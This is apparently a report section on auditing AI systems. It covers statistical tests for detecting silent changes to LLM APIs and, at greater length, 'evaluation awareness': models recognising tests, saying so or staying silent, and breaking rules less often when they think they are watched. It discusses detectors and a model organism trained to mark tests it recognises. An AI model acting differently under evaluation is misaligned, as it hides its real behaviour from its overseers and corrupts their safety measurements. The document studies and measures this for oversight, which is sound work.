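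Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. A program compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates:

distance = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

The test measures the distance between a set of old answers and a set of new ones. The old set can come from published weights or from the same API at an earlier date. If nothing has changed, an old answer resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, so the distance is close to zero. To find out how large a distance chance can produce, the program shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time. The test had a median power of 77.4% at the 5% significance level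 against quantized and watermarked models.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test in which the evaluator asks the API for only one answer to each of 100 prompts. The evaluator also generates 100 answers to each prompt with a trusted local copy of the model. A program then ranks the API's answer among the local ones by how predictable its words are to the local model. If the models are the same, the ranks spread evenly between lowest and highest. The prompts are ordinary user messages, so a dishonest provider would struggle to recognise the test requests and send them to the genuine model. Evaluators can't use the method on a closed model, because they have no copy of it.

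### Log-probability tracking and border inputs

Before a language model picks a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could pick, and some services return the logarithms of the highest ones. These numbers can shift before any word of the output changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them as follows:

1. Send the prompt "x" ten times, asking each time for one token of output and the list of log probabilities.
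2. Do the same at a later date.
3. If a token is missing from one of the lists, give it the lowest value in that list.
4. Average each token's log probability over the ten old lists and over the ten new ones.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens.
6. Shuffle the 20 lists between the two sets many times, and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

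For example, if one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.62 and another's from −1.20 to −1.14, the differences are 0.12 and 0.06, which average 0.09. If three of 1,000 shuffles give 0.09 or more, the p-value is 0.003, so a test at the 1% level raises an alarm.

The method only works where the service returns log probabilities. Of 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% did so. (An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.)

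Border-input tracking needs only the output text. At temperature 0, a small change to the model leaves the first token of most answers the same. But on prompts where two tokens are so close that rounding decides between them, a tiny change can break the tie. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, call these prompts border inputs and use them in four steps:

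1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0, and keep those that produce more than one answer.
2. Send five of these prompts 50 times each, and record how often each token appears.
3. At each later check, send each of the five prompts three times.
4. For each prompt, add up the absolute changes in the tokens' frequencies and halve the sum. Average the result over the five prompts.

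If a prompt used to produce two tokens equally often and now always produces one of them, the distance is (0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.5. But three answers per prompt is a very small sample. When two tokens are equally likely, all three answers agree a quarter of the time even if the model hasn't changed. All five prompts would do this at once in only about one check in 1,000, so averaging over several prompts makes false alarms much rarer.

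| Method | Access needed | API requests per check | Detection | Alarms when only the type of GPU differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 10, one token each | AUROC 0.92 on TinyChange | Not reported |
| Border-input tracking | Output text | 15, one token each | AUROC 0.90 on TinyChange | Not reported |
| Model equality testing | Output text | 250, up to 50 tokens each | Median power 77%; AUROC 0.67 on TinyChange | 8% to 14% |
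| Rank-based uniformity test | Output text and a local copy of the model | 100, up to 30 tokens each | Average power 39% to 64% against 4-bit models | 6% to 9% |

For the last column, Zhu, Ye and colleagues ran the same three models on two types of graphics processor and tested for differences at the 5% level, with 100 requests per test for both methods. Rates above 5% may reflect real numerical differences between the processors, so an evaluator has to decide beforehand whether different hardware counts as a change.

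Their power figures are averages over every share of requests that a provider might send to the altered model, from none to all. Against 8-bit versions of two of the three models, the average power of the rank-based test was about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. Formatting can also distort a test's results. Model equality testing flagged Mistral-7B on one service in every trial because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the model in 21% of trials.

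### Validating detectors on small modifications

To measure the errors of change detectors, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 slightly altered versions of a model. Some are trained for 1 to 512 extra steps. Others have random noise added to their weights, or some weights set to zero. Chauvin and colleagues applied the benchmark to five open-weight models, which produced 290 versions.

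For each original model, the researchers ran 1,000 comparisons of the model with itself to show what scores a detector gives when nothing has changed. They then ran 1,000 comparisons of each altered version with its original and summarised the results as an AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen comparison with a real change higher than a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

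Log-probability tracking detected the TinyChange modifications with an AUROC of 0.915, and hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions had an AUROC of 0.878, with an overlapping confidence interval, but would cost $332 a year. Model equality testing reached 0.670 and would cost $146 a year. It did much worse than in its original study because many of the TinyChange modifications are very small. Log-probability tracking reached an AUROC of 0.9 when 0.1% of a model's weights were removed, while model equality testing reached that level only when half were removed.

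The study of border inputs used nine models and a wider range of modifications. Border-input tracking reached 0.90 for $2.20 a year, while model equality testing at temperature 0 reached 0.88 for $67.

An overall AUROC depends on the benchmark's mix of easy and hard modifications, so it is not the chance of catching the next real update. The number of training steps is also a poor guide to how hard an update is to detect. Every method had difficulty detecting low-rank adaptation, a form of training that adjusts far fewer parameters than ordinary training. In one model, a step of low-rank adaptation moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary training.

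TinyChange also leaves out some changes that providers make, including quantization and new system prompts. All its models have at most nine billion parameters. The researchers simulated other users' traffic, which affects rounding. But a live service may also spread requests over several kinds of hardware, so the false-alarm rate could be higher there.

### Testing every day

A detector with few false alarms in a single comparison can still produce many when an evaluator runs it daily. If the evaluator tests an unchanged model at the 1% level each day and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 90 days is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. An evaluator who monitors 50 unchanged models for that long should expect about 45 false alarms.

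The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) uses it when comparing many features of a model's text, such as sentiment and vocabulary. To keep the total risk of a false alarm over 90 days to 5%, each daily test must use a level of 0.056%. The stricter level lowers the test's power. It also requires more shuffles, because 1,000 shuffles cannot produce a p-value below 0.1%.

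An evaluator can also keep the 1% level and repeat the test with new outputs after each alarm. If the two tests are independent, both give a false alarm on 0.01% of days, so the chance of this happening at least once in 90 days is about 0.9%. But the tests are not independent if both use the same set of old outputs, because an unusual set could cause both alarms. The evaluator should save a spare set at the start, because no more outputs can be collected once the provider withdraws the old version.

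*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes monitoring with e-values, which work like the gambler's fortune in a confidence sequence. An evaluator who raises an alarm only when the e-value reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

### Changes on live services

Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking to check 189 endpoints every hour for parts of a period of more than four months. In total, they collected 42.8 years of monitoring, or about 375,000 hourly checks, which would have produced about 3,750 false alarms at the 1% significance level. They therefore counted a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

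The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. No provider they contacted confirmed any of them, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmed cases, the researchers can't tell how many of the 37 were real or how many other changes they missed. The strict rule probably missed many small changes, so the AUROC from TinyChange is a poor guide to the sensitivity of this monitoring.

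In the study of border inputs, daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched a changelog entry from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. This match confirms that the method can detect a complete replacement, but is not evidence that the method catches subtle updates on live services.

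Gao and colleagues had a firmer basis for comparison, because Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints gave outputs that differed detectably from those of the published weights.

### What an alarm leaves open

None of these results shows whether a model became less safe or a scanner less accurate. Log-probability tracking cannot even distinguish a new model from new serving software. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two endpoints' outputs was only moderately related to their difference in accuracy on a programming benchmark (R² = 0.39). Some pairs of endpoints had similar accuracy but very different outputs because they failed in different ways.

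Measuring a change in safety takes far more data than detecting that something changed. Suppose an update doubles the share of runs with a violation from 2% to 4%. Even with perfect reviewers, an evaluator would need about 1,100 independent transcripts from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the 5% level. The scanner's flag rate would rise only from 6.5% to 8%, so an evaluator using the scanner alone would need about 4,700 transcripts from each version. The 4,700 figure assumes that the update did not change the scanner's error rates.

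A model may have changed even if a test raises no alarm. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which uses model equality testing on resold access to commercial models, warns that passing the test does not certify faithful service, since the test covers only the prompts sampled. For example, a test that sends only the prompt "x" would miss a new filter that blocks requests about weapons.

Benchmarks can miss a regression that users notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses in 2025. According to the study of border inputs, the bugs went undetected for weeks and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company as admitting that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.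 Anthropic's privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problems occurred.

A benchmark could miss such a fault. If the affected 16% of requests succeeded five percentage points less often, the overall score would fall by 0.8 points, which is less than the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between identical runs on SWE-bench Verified.

Scoring each risk separately makes some regressions easier to see. If 50 of 1,000 tasks test refusals and the pass rate on those 50 falls from 90% to 60%, the overall score drops by only 1.5 points, assuming the other results stay the same. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) compared several model versions in *Test Before You Deploy* and reported that tests aimed at particular risks can reveal regressions that overall metrics miss.

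### Which checks to rerun

Many earlier results remain usable once the evaluator knows what changed. If the cause of a change is unknown, it is safest to treat the model as new and rerun the checks in the first row.

| What changed | Checks to rerun | What the evaluator can usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the tested model | Full evaluation; human labels on a random sample of new transcripts; tests of whether the model recognises an evaluation | Known-answer controls of the harness |
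| Serving software, hardware or precision | Change detection and a sample of tasks; the full evaluation if the results differ | Known-answer controls; the scanner's error rates if behaviour is unchanged |
| System prompt, filter or routing | Refusal and safety tests; human labels on a random sample; tests of whether the model recognises an evaluation | Known-answer controls |
| Judge or scanner | Labelled cases not used in development; stored transcripts | All runs of the tested model |
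| Harness, scorer or environment | Known-answer controls; scoring of saved outputs; runs of a frozen model | Human labels on old transcripts |
| Task set | Reference solutions for new tasks; old and new models on the same tasks | Results on unchanged tasks |
| Statistics | Calculation of every earlier result | All runs and verdicts |

Some changes affect more than one row. For example, a new model may write its tool calls in a format that the harness cannot read, so the evaluator should look through some of the model's failures even if the harness still passes its controls.

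Abraham and Bucknall propose similar rules for providers. A large shift in capability or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in outputs would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as the system prompt would require a public record. Their thresholds are only illustrations, and they warn that a provider could keep its model stable on the reference prompts while its behavior drifts on others.

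### Frozen models and stored transcripts

Evaluators can use stored transcripts to separate drift in the scanner from drift in the tested model. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the evaluator runs June's scanner on March's transcripts and it flags 9% of them instead of 6.5%. The transcripts are the same, so the scanner accounts for 2.5 points of the rise to 12%, and the other three points remain to be explained.

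If people have already labelled the March transcripts, the evaluator can also update the scanner's error rates. Suppose the scanner still catches 16 of the 20 violations but now wrongly flags 74 of the 980 clean transcripts, so its specificity has fallen from 95% to 92.4%. The Rogan–Gladen correction then gives a violation rate of 6.1% for June, compared with 9.3% using the old specificity. The evaluator should compare the verdicts one by one, because new false alarms and newly missed violations can cancel out in the total.

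Old transcripts can't show whether the scanner misses a new kind of violation, so people also need to label a random sample from June.

The evaluator can check the harness and its environment by running a frozen model, one whose weights, software and settings the evaluator has saved. If the model solved 60% of the tasks in March and 50% in June, and the drop is larger than its usual variation between runs, the harness or environment has probably changed. The frozen model has to be able to solve some of the tasks, because if it already fails them all, its score can't fall when a task breaks. A hosted model with a pinned name is a poor choice because the provider may change how it serves the model.

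Statistics can change even when the models, runs and verdicts stay the same. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its results on tasks of different lengths. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the regularization, a technique that keeps the curve from following chance patterns too closely. Fixing it lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less.

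Suppose METR had published a horizon of five hours for one model before the fix, and found five hours for a newer model afterwards. The two would look equal, but if the fix lowered the older model's figure by 20%, to four hours, the newer model's horizon would be 25% longer. Old figures have to be recalculated from the original runs, because the size of the correction varies between models and no single multiplier would correct them all.

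METR had also changed its tasks two months earlier. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and found that the trend in time horizons was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the two versions of the measure separately and links to the analysis code and raw data, so others can apply the same calculation to old and new models.

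## Measuring whether the model recognises a test

After a model update, an evaluator should check again whether the model recognises the evaluation as a test. Researchers use the name "evaluation awareness" for three different things:

- The model can tell a test from ordinary use when someone asks it to.
- The model remarks, unprompted, that it is probably in a test (verbalised awareness).
- The model recognises the test and doesn't mention it (unverbalised awareness).

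A model may be able to recognise tests but rarely consider whether it is in one. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore study a model's ability to distinguish evaluation from deployment (ordinary use) separately from its tendency to do so. They examine both in simulated scenarios where the model works as a research assistant at an AI company.

### What each method measures

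The simplest method is to show the model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. This measures the model's ability to recognise a test, but it can't show whether the model did so during the original task, because the question raises the possibility.

A judge can also search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. If false alarms are rare, the result is a lower bound on recognition, because the model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

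Researchers can also look for recognition in the model's activations, which could reveal awareness that the model doesn't verbalise. To validate such a detector, they need to know which prompts the model recognised as tests, but they often label prompts by their source instead. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, explain why the two labels differ. Ordinary users sometimes test a chatbot with jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around its safety training, and a model may mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request.

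The table shows a made-up example with 1,000 prompts.

| | Model recognises a test | Model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from benchmarks | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Prompts from users | 50 | 450 | 500 |

A perfect detector of recognition would flag the 250 prompts that the model recognised, but scoring it by source would give it a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. A detector that flagged every benchmark prompt would get a perfect score by source, but it would miss 50 of the recognised prompts and wrongly flag 300 that the model did not recognise.

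### EvalDetectBench

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models recognise tests when asked. It uses 746 transcripts, 413 from 29 benchmarks and 333 from deployment, including public chats and coding sessions that users had shared. The tested model reads a transcript and answers up to five questions, each with two possible answers. One is whether the interaction was meant to accomplish a practical task or to measure the model's performance. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to an evaluation.

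An earlier benchmark used the same five questions for every model, chosen because they worked well for GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues instead choose questions separately for each model from a list of 20. A program tries all 21,699 possible sets of up to five questions on a fifth of the transcripts and keeps the set that best separates test from deployment transcripts, as measured by AUROC.

Li and colleagues tried the method on four models and measured AUROC on transcripts the program had not used to choose the questions. AUROC was 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.82 for GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the old questions worked about as well as the newly chosen ones. Choosing questions for each model raised AUROC by up to 0.08, but did not raise it for three of the six models in a wider comparison.

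On the full set of transcripts, the AUROC of 12 models ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. In each of the three closed-model families, the newest model scored highest. All 12 models date from April 2025 to March 2026, so later models may well score higher.

The result depends on which question the evaluator asks. On transcripts from GDPval, a benchmark of professional office work, GPT-5.4 almost never said the motivation was to measure its performance. When asked whether the same transcripts came from a benchmark or a production setting, it nearly always said a benchmark. In one transcript, the user requests a financial spreadsheet and adds that the final message will be graded. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the mention of grading as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 replied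 that real workflows also include review criteria.

Some of the labels are also debatable. The deployment transcripts include 20 based on prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. A model that calls these a test is arguably right, but the benchmark counts the answer as an error. Transcripts drawn from Real Toxicity Prompts, a collection of toxic text, appear under both the test and deployment labels.

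A high score for a single benchmark means little without a comparison. Three leading models gave a group of well-known benchmarks an average score above 0.83, which suggests that these benchmarks are easy to recognise. But when the researchers asked six models a different pair of questions about real coding sessions, the average score was still about 0.5.

### The effect of who wrote the transcript

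Those coding sessions came from an experiment on a source of bias. Many of the test transcripts come from the tested model's own runs, while other models wrote many of the deployment transcripts, so the tested model could tell the two groups apart partly by writing style.

To measure this effect, Li and colleagues took deployment transcripts written by six models and had each of the six score about 50 transcripts by every writer, including itself. All the transcripts came from real use, so the writer should have made no difference. In fact, every model gave the lowest scores to transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5, on average 0.155 below the others. An analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among its possible causes, gave these shares:

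| Source of variation | Share of the variance in scores |
|---|---|
| Model that wrote the transcript | 11.25% |
| Model that scored it | 27.08% |
| Particular combination of writer and scorer | 3.21% |
| Everything else | 58.47% |

The share of the variance linked to the model that wrote the transcript could have come from the users, since people may give different tasks to different models. To check, the researchers kept only the user's first message and had each scoring model write its own reply. This share fell from 2.8% with the original reply to 1.0% with the new one. Without its replies, Opus 4.5's transcripts went from looking the least like tests to looking the most like them. Writing style therefore seems to be the main cause of the differences between writers.

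Replacing the end of a transcript doesn't solve the problem. The researchers removed up to nine of the last messages and had the scoring model write new ones, and the writer still explained between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variance. They recommend using deployment transcripts from the tested model's own family where possible. When there are too few of these, they correct the scores of the deployment transcripts in four steps:

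1. Group the transcripts by the writer's family and by whether they are chats or agent sessions.
2. Subtract the group's average from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation, giving z.
3. Calculate an adjusted score: own-family average + own-family standard deviation × z.
4. Combine the two: corrected score = 0.9 × original score + 0.1 × adjusted score.

For example, a group might have an average of 0.60 and an own-family average of 0.40, both with a standard deviation of 0.30. A transcript in the group that scores 1.0 has a z-score of 1.33, so its adjusted score is 0.80 and its corrected score is 0.98.

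Li and colleagues tested the correction on six models for which they had deployment transcripts from the model's own family, using the AUROC on those transcripts as the reference. The correction raised the AUROC on the mixed transcripts by 0.03 to 0.07 and brought it closer to the reference for all six models. It also raised the rank correlation with the reference across models from 0.83 to 0.89. This is the smallest improvement possible with six models, and swapping two neighbouring models in the ranking is enough to produce it.

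Part of the gain in AUROC may come from breaking ties. With at most five questions, scores can take only a few values, so many deployment transcripts tie with test transcripts. AUROC counts each tie as half a success. The transcript in the example used to tie with every test transcript that scored 1.0. At 0.98 it ranks below all of them, which counts as a full success, even though the tested model's answers are the same. An evaluator could estimate this effect by lowering every deployment score by the same tiny amount and seeing how much AUROC rises.

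The correction is also deliberately weak. Li and colleagues limit the adjustment to 10% because some groups are small and their averages unreliable. This leaves 81% of the variance between the group averages in place. They call the method "a pragmatic correction rather than a debiased estimator with known error bounds". The own-family reference is imperfect too, and public transcripts may not resemble a provider's real traffic.

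The correction also can't fix problems caused by asking the model whether it is being tested. The question itself may make the model more suspicious. If it raises suspicion equally for every transcript, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the effect may be larger for ambiguous transcripts. The model could also lie. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on what the model would recognise unprompted, which holds only if the model answers honestly and the questions bring out its full ability.

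### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

A model can become better at recognising tests while mentioning them less often. Donnelly and colleagues cite such a case, which AISI reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). AISI spent three working days testing whether an early snapshot of the model would sabotage safety research, and compared the snapshot with two earlier models. AISI later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final version.

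| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions an evaluation unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognises a single simulated interaction when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picks the simulation out of two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |

An evaluator who looked only at the first row would have concluded that Opus 4.6 was less aware of tests than Opus 4.5.

The second row probably exaggerates the improvement. A model that becomes more likely to call any conversation an evaluation will recognise more simulations but also misjudge more real conversations, and AISI's summary gives no error rate for real ones. Asking the model which of two conversations is a simulation avoids this problem, because exactly one of them is. On that measure, Opus 4.6 scored eight points higher than Opus 4.5.

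A rough calculation shows how much a model's readiness to call any conversation an evaluation could matter. It assumes that the model's suspicion of being tested is normally distributed in both real conversations and simulations, with equal spread. On that assumption, the figures for Opus 4.5 imply that it mistakes about 2% of real conversations for evaluations, and those for Opus 4.6 imply about 10%. If Opus 4.6 made this mistake as rarely as Opus 4.5, it would recognise about 22% of the simulations instead of 45.5%.

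Opus 4.6 may have recognised the test in many interactions only because AISI asked, so it would also be wrong to subtract 2.3% from 45.5% and conclude that it silently recognised the test in 43% of them. Anthropic's investigations did find high rates of unverbalised awareness, and the system card describes the model as "not consistently forthright about this awareness". That conclusion depends on how reliably the methods used can detect unverbalised awareness.

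The rate of unprompted remarks also depends on the tests. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, saw high levels of verbalised awareness of testing in early versions of Opus 4.6. Apollo decided that its tests would provide little evidence without substantial further work and gave no formal assessment.

### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism to check methods for detecting unverbalised awareness of testing. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on invented documents about a family of models called X100, which add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. After further training, the organism produced the sign but seldom mentioned tests in its reasoning. The sign serves as the organism's own label for each prompt, so a detector can be tested on predicting where the sign will appear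 without being given its meaning.

A judge flagged reasoning traces in which the model remarked that the user's purpose was to evaluate it or that the prompt looked like a test question. Remarks about the user's purpose fell from 8.8% of the base model's traces to 0.3% of the organism's, and remarks about test questions fell from 10.1% to 3.4%. One of the researchers reviewed 50 traces by hand and agreed with the judge on 47. The other three were false alarms by the judge. The researcher found no missed remarks in the 15 traces that the judge had not flagged, but with so small a sample, the judge could still miss remarks in up to about 18% of such traces.

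The researchers then validated the marker. The base model almost never wrote it. The organism usually gave the same result when asked the same question again, so the marker is not mainly random. The system prompt always said that the model belonged to the X100 family, and the researchers also tried adding that it was or wasn't being evaluated. The table shows how often the marker appeared.

| Dataset | No statement | "Being evaluated" | "Not being evaluated" |
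|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| StrongREJECT (harmful requests) | 2.6% | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| SG-Bench (judging whether an answer is safe) | 1.1% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentHarm (harmful tasks with tools) | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Agentic Misalignment (an AI in a simulated company) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
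| WildChat (real user conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

How often the marker appears depends on what the model is told about its situation. Telling the model that an enterprise customer was using it had much less effect, and the marker still appeared on 98.3% of MMLU questions. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a model can be deployed and evaluated at the same time.

Without a statement in the system prompt, the marker is a poor indicator of which datasets are tests. It appeared more often in real user conversations than in responses to HarmBench's harmful requests. Some of the user conversations may look like tests, since the base model also mentioned testing in some of them. But that doesn't explain the low rates on the safety and agentic datasets.

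One reason is that the marker follows only one kind of clue. On 3,176 matched prompts, it appeared in 72.4% of cases where the base model had said that the prompt looked like a test question, and in 16.5% of the others. It appeared in only 10.6% of cases where the base model had suspected that the user wanted to evaluate it, and in 23.7% of the others. The base model voiced this suspicion on 14% of the HarmBench prompts, so the organism may have missed clues that the base model noticed.

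The marker itself seems to fail on the agentic datasets. Telling the model that it is being evaluated is a known-answer control, since the marker should then appear every time. Even then, it appeared in only 6.3% of AgentHarm runs and 0.4% of Agentic Misalignment runs. The researchers suggest that tasks with tools differ too much from the organism's training data. A missing marker on these datasets is therefore almost no evidence that the model failed to recognise the test.

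### Why the detectors did not recover the marker

Donnelly and colleagues tested three kinds of detector. They built every detector on the base model, so that none could learn what the marker meant, then applied the detectors to the organism's activations before the marker appeared.

A linear probe measures how far an activation points in a chosen direction. In the simplest version, the researchers give the model pairs of opening sentences, one saying that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an evaluator. Then:

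direction = average activation for evaluation sentences − average activation for deployment sentences

score = (activation for the prompt · direction) ÷ length of the direction

Other probes learned their direction from places in the base model's reasoning where it was about to mention a test.

The Jacobian Lens replaces the later layers with their average effect to estimate which words an activation pushes the model towards. The best version compared words such as "benchmark" and "graded" with words such as "customer" and "genuine". The researchers asked the Activation Oracle, a trained copy of the base model, whether the organism believed it was in evaluation or deployment.

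The table gives the AUROC for predicting the marker just before the model began to reason, which is where the detectors worked best. The prompts in EvalAwareBench and Triggers contain hints of a test.

| Dataset | Best linear probe | Best Jacobian Lens score | Best Activation Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
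| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

These figures are biased upward because each is the best result from a set of ten probes, 22 versions of the lens or 18 versions of the oracle question. The researchers also tried 12 directions unrelated to testing. At the same point, the 95th percentile of these directions' scores was 0.69, higher than the best probe's median of 0.66. The Activation Oracle's median of 0.63 is only slightly better than the base model's 0.58 without the oracle's training.

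The BBH results are inflated as well. Every BBH prompt in the experiment begins with either "Answer" or "Make". That first word alone predicts the marker with an AUROC of 0.97, so a detector could score well on BBH by telling the two words apart.

The detectors may have failed because the model recognises the test only later, while reasoning. But most scores got worse when the researchers read activations from the middle of the reasoning, so timing can't fully explain the failures. The organism's training may also have changed how the model represents a test, which would make detectors built on the base model work less well.

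Errors in the marker could also lower the AUROC. If the model had silently recognised a fifth of the unmarked prompts as tests, even a perfect detector of recognition would have an AUROC of only 0.90. For a perfect detector to score 0.52, as seen on Triggers, the model would need to have recognised 96% of the unmarked prompts. Missing markers are therefore unlikely to explain such a low score on their own.

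A direction can also influence the marker without predicting it. When the researchers pushed the organism's activations along one probe's direction, the marker rate on HarmBench rose from 5.0% to 40.8%. The same probe had a median AUROC of 0.49 when used as a detector. Showing that a direction changes the model's output therefore doesn't show that it can detect recognition in a particular transcript.

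### Why other studies find that probes work

That probe's direction came from 16 pairs of sentences, and another study got much better results with the same pairs. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used them to build probes for six open-weight models and tested whether the probes could distinguish WildChat conversations from prompts in MASK, a test of honesty. In every model, at least one layer gave an AUROC above 0.7.

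Both results can be correct, because the probes had different tasks. Heidari and colleagues compared prompts from different sources, so a probe could succeed by detecting anything that distinguishes the sources, such as subject or length. Donnelly and colleagues compared prompts within a single dataset and asked which ones the model would mark. In the made-up example near the start of this section, the detector that flags every benchmark prompt has an AUROC of 1 for identifying a prompt's source. Its AUROC for recognition within either source is 0.5, because it gives every prompt from that source the same score.

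Heidari and colleagues also found little agreement between probes and a model's own remarks. A judge scored 3,000 answers per model for remarks about testing, and the correlation between the judge's scores and the probe's was below 0.19 at every layer. In four of the six models, random directions correlated with the judge's scores at least as well as the probe did. These results are weaker evidence against the probes than they seem, because at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no such remark, and the model may have recognised the test in some of those without saying so.

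A probe may detect a prompt's format rather than the model's recognition of a test. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), researchers rewrote deployment prompts in benchmark formats such as multiple choice, and an ordinary probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten prompts as evaluations. Rewriting prompts in an academic tone had almost no effect. A probe trained on pairs in which format did not reveal the source misclassified 7.2% of the deployment prompts in benchmark formats, and still identified all the evaluation prompts written in a casual style. But neither probe classified harmful requests from two safety benchmarks as evaluations.

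An evaluator should therefore test an awareness detector on prompts with matched formats and measure its AUROC within each dataset as well as across them. The evaluator should also run neutral directions through the same layer selection, to show what score chance can produce. Chats and agent runs need separate results, since even the marker works on one and fails on the other.

A detector with a modest AUROC is of little practical use on single transcripts. If the model in the running example silently recognised the test in 300 of the 1,000 transcripts, a detector with the Jacobian Lens's median AUROC of 0.72 could be set to wrongly flag 5% of the other 700, or 35 transcripts. If the detector's scores for the two groups again follow normal curves of equal width, it would correctly flag about 61 of the 300 and miss 239.

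## Estimating how test recognition changes the result

A model may recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else, so recognition distorts a score only if the model acts on it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore distinguishes between recognising an evaluation, saying that it is one, and acting on that recognition.

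### When recognition changes a score

Suppose that a model recognises the test in 600 of 1,000 runs. It breaks a rule in 1% of those runs and in 10% of the other 400, which makes 6 + 40 = 46 violations:

test rate = 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%

If the model never takes deployment inputs for tests, and they otherwise match the test tasks, it will break a rule in 10% of its ordinary work. A perfect scanner would still report 4.6%. But if the model broke rules in 10% of runs whether or not it recognised the test, the test would correctly report 10%. In general, when the tasks match:

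test rate − deployment rate = (share recognised in the test − share taken for tests in deployment) × (rate when recognised − rate when not)

If either bracket is zero, recognition causes no error. If the model also mistook 10% of real inputs for tests, its deployment rate would be 9.1% and the test result would be 4.5 percentage points too low. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) looks for a difference in the first bracket by comparing how often the model mentions being tested in evaluations and in deployment traffic.

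An evaluator might try to correct the score by discarding the runs in which a detector finds awareness. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 would sort the runs like this:

| | Called aware | Called unaware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test recognised | 420 | 180 | 600 |
| Test not recognised | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Violations | 8.2 | 37.8 | 46 |

Among the 540 runs called unaware, the violation rate is 7.0%. That is closer to 10% but still too low, because a third of these runs are ones the detector missed. An evaluator who knew the detector's error rates could recover the two original rates, x for recognised runs and y for the others, from the two columns:

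420x + 40y = 8.2 and 180x + 360y = 37.8, so x = 1% and y = 10%

This works only if the detector's mistakes are unrelated to whether the model breaks a rule. The detectors of unstated awareness that Donnelly and colleagues tested were also much less accurate than this one.

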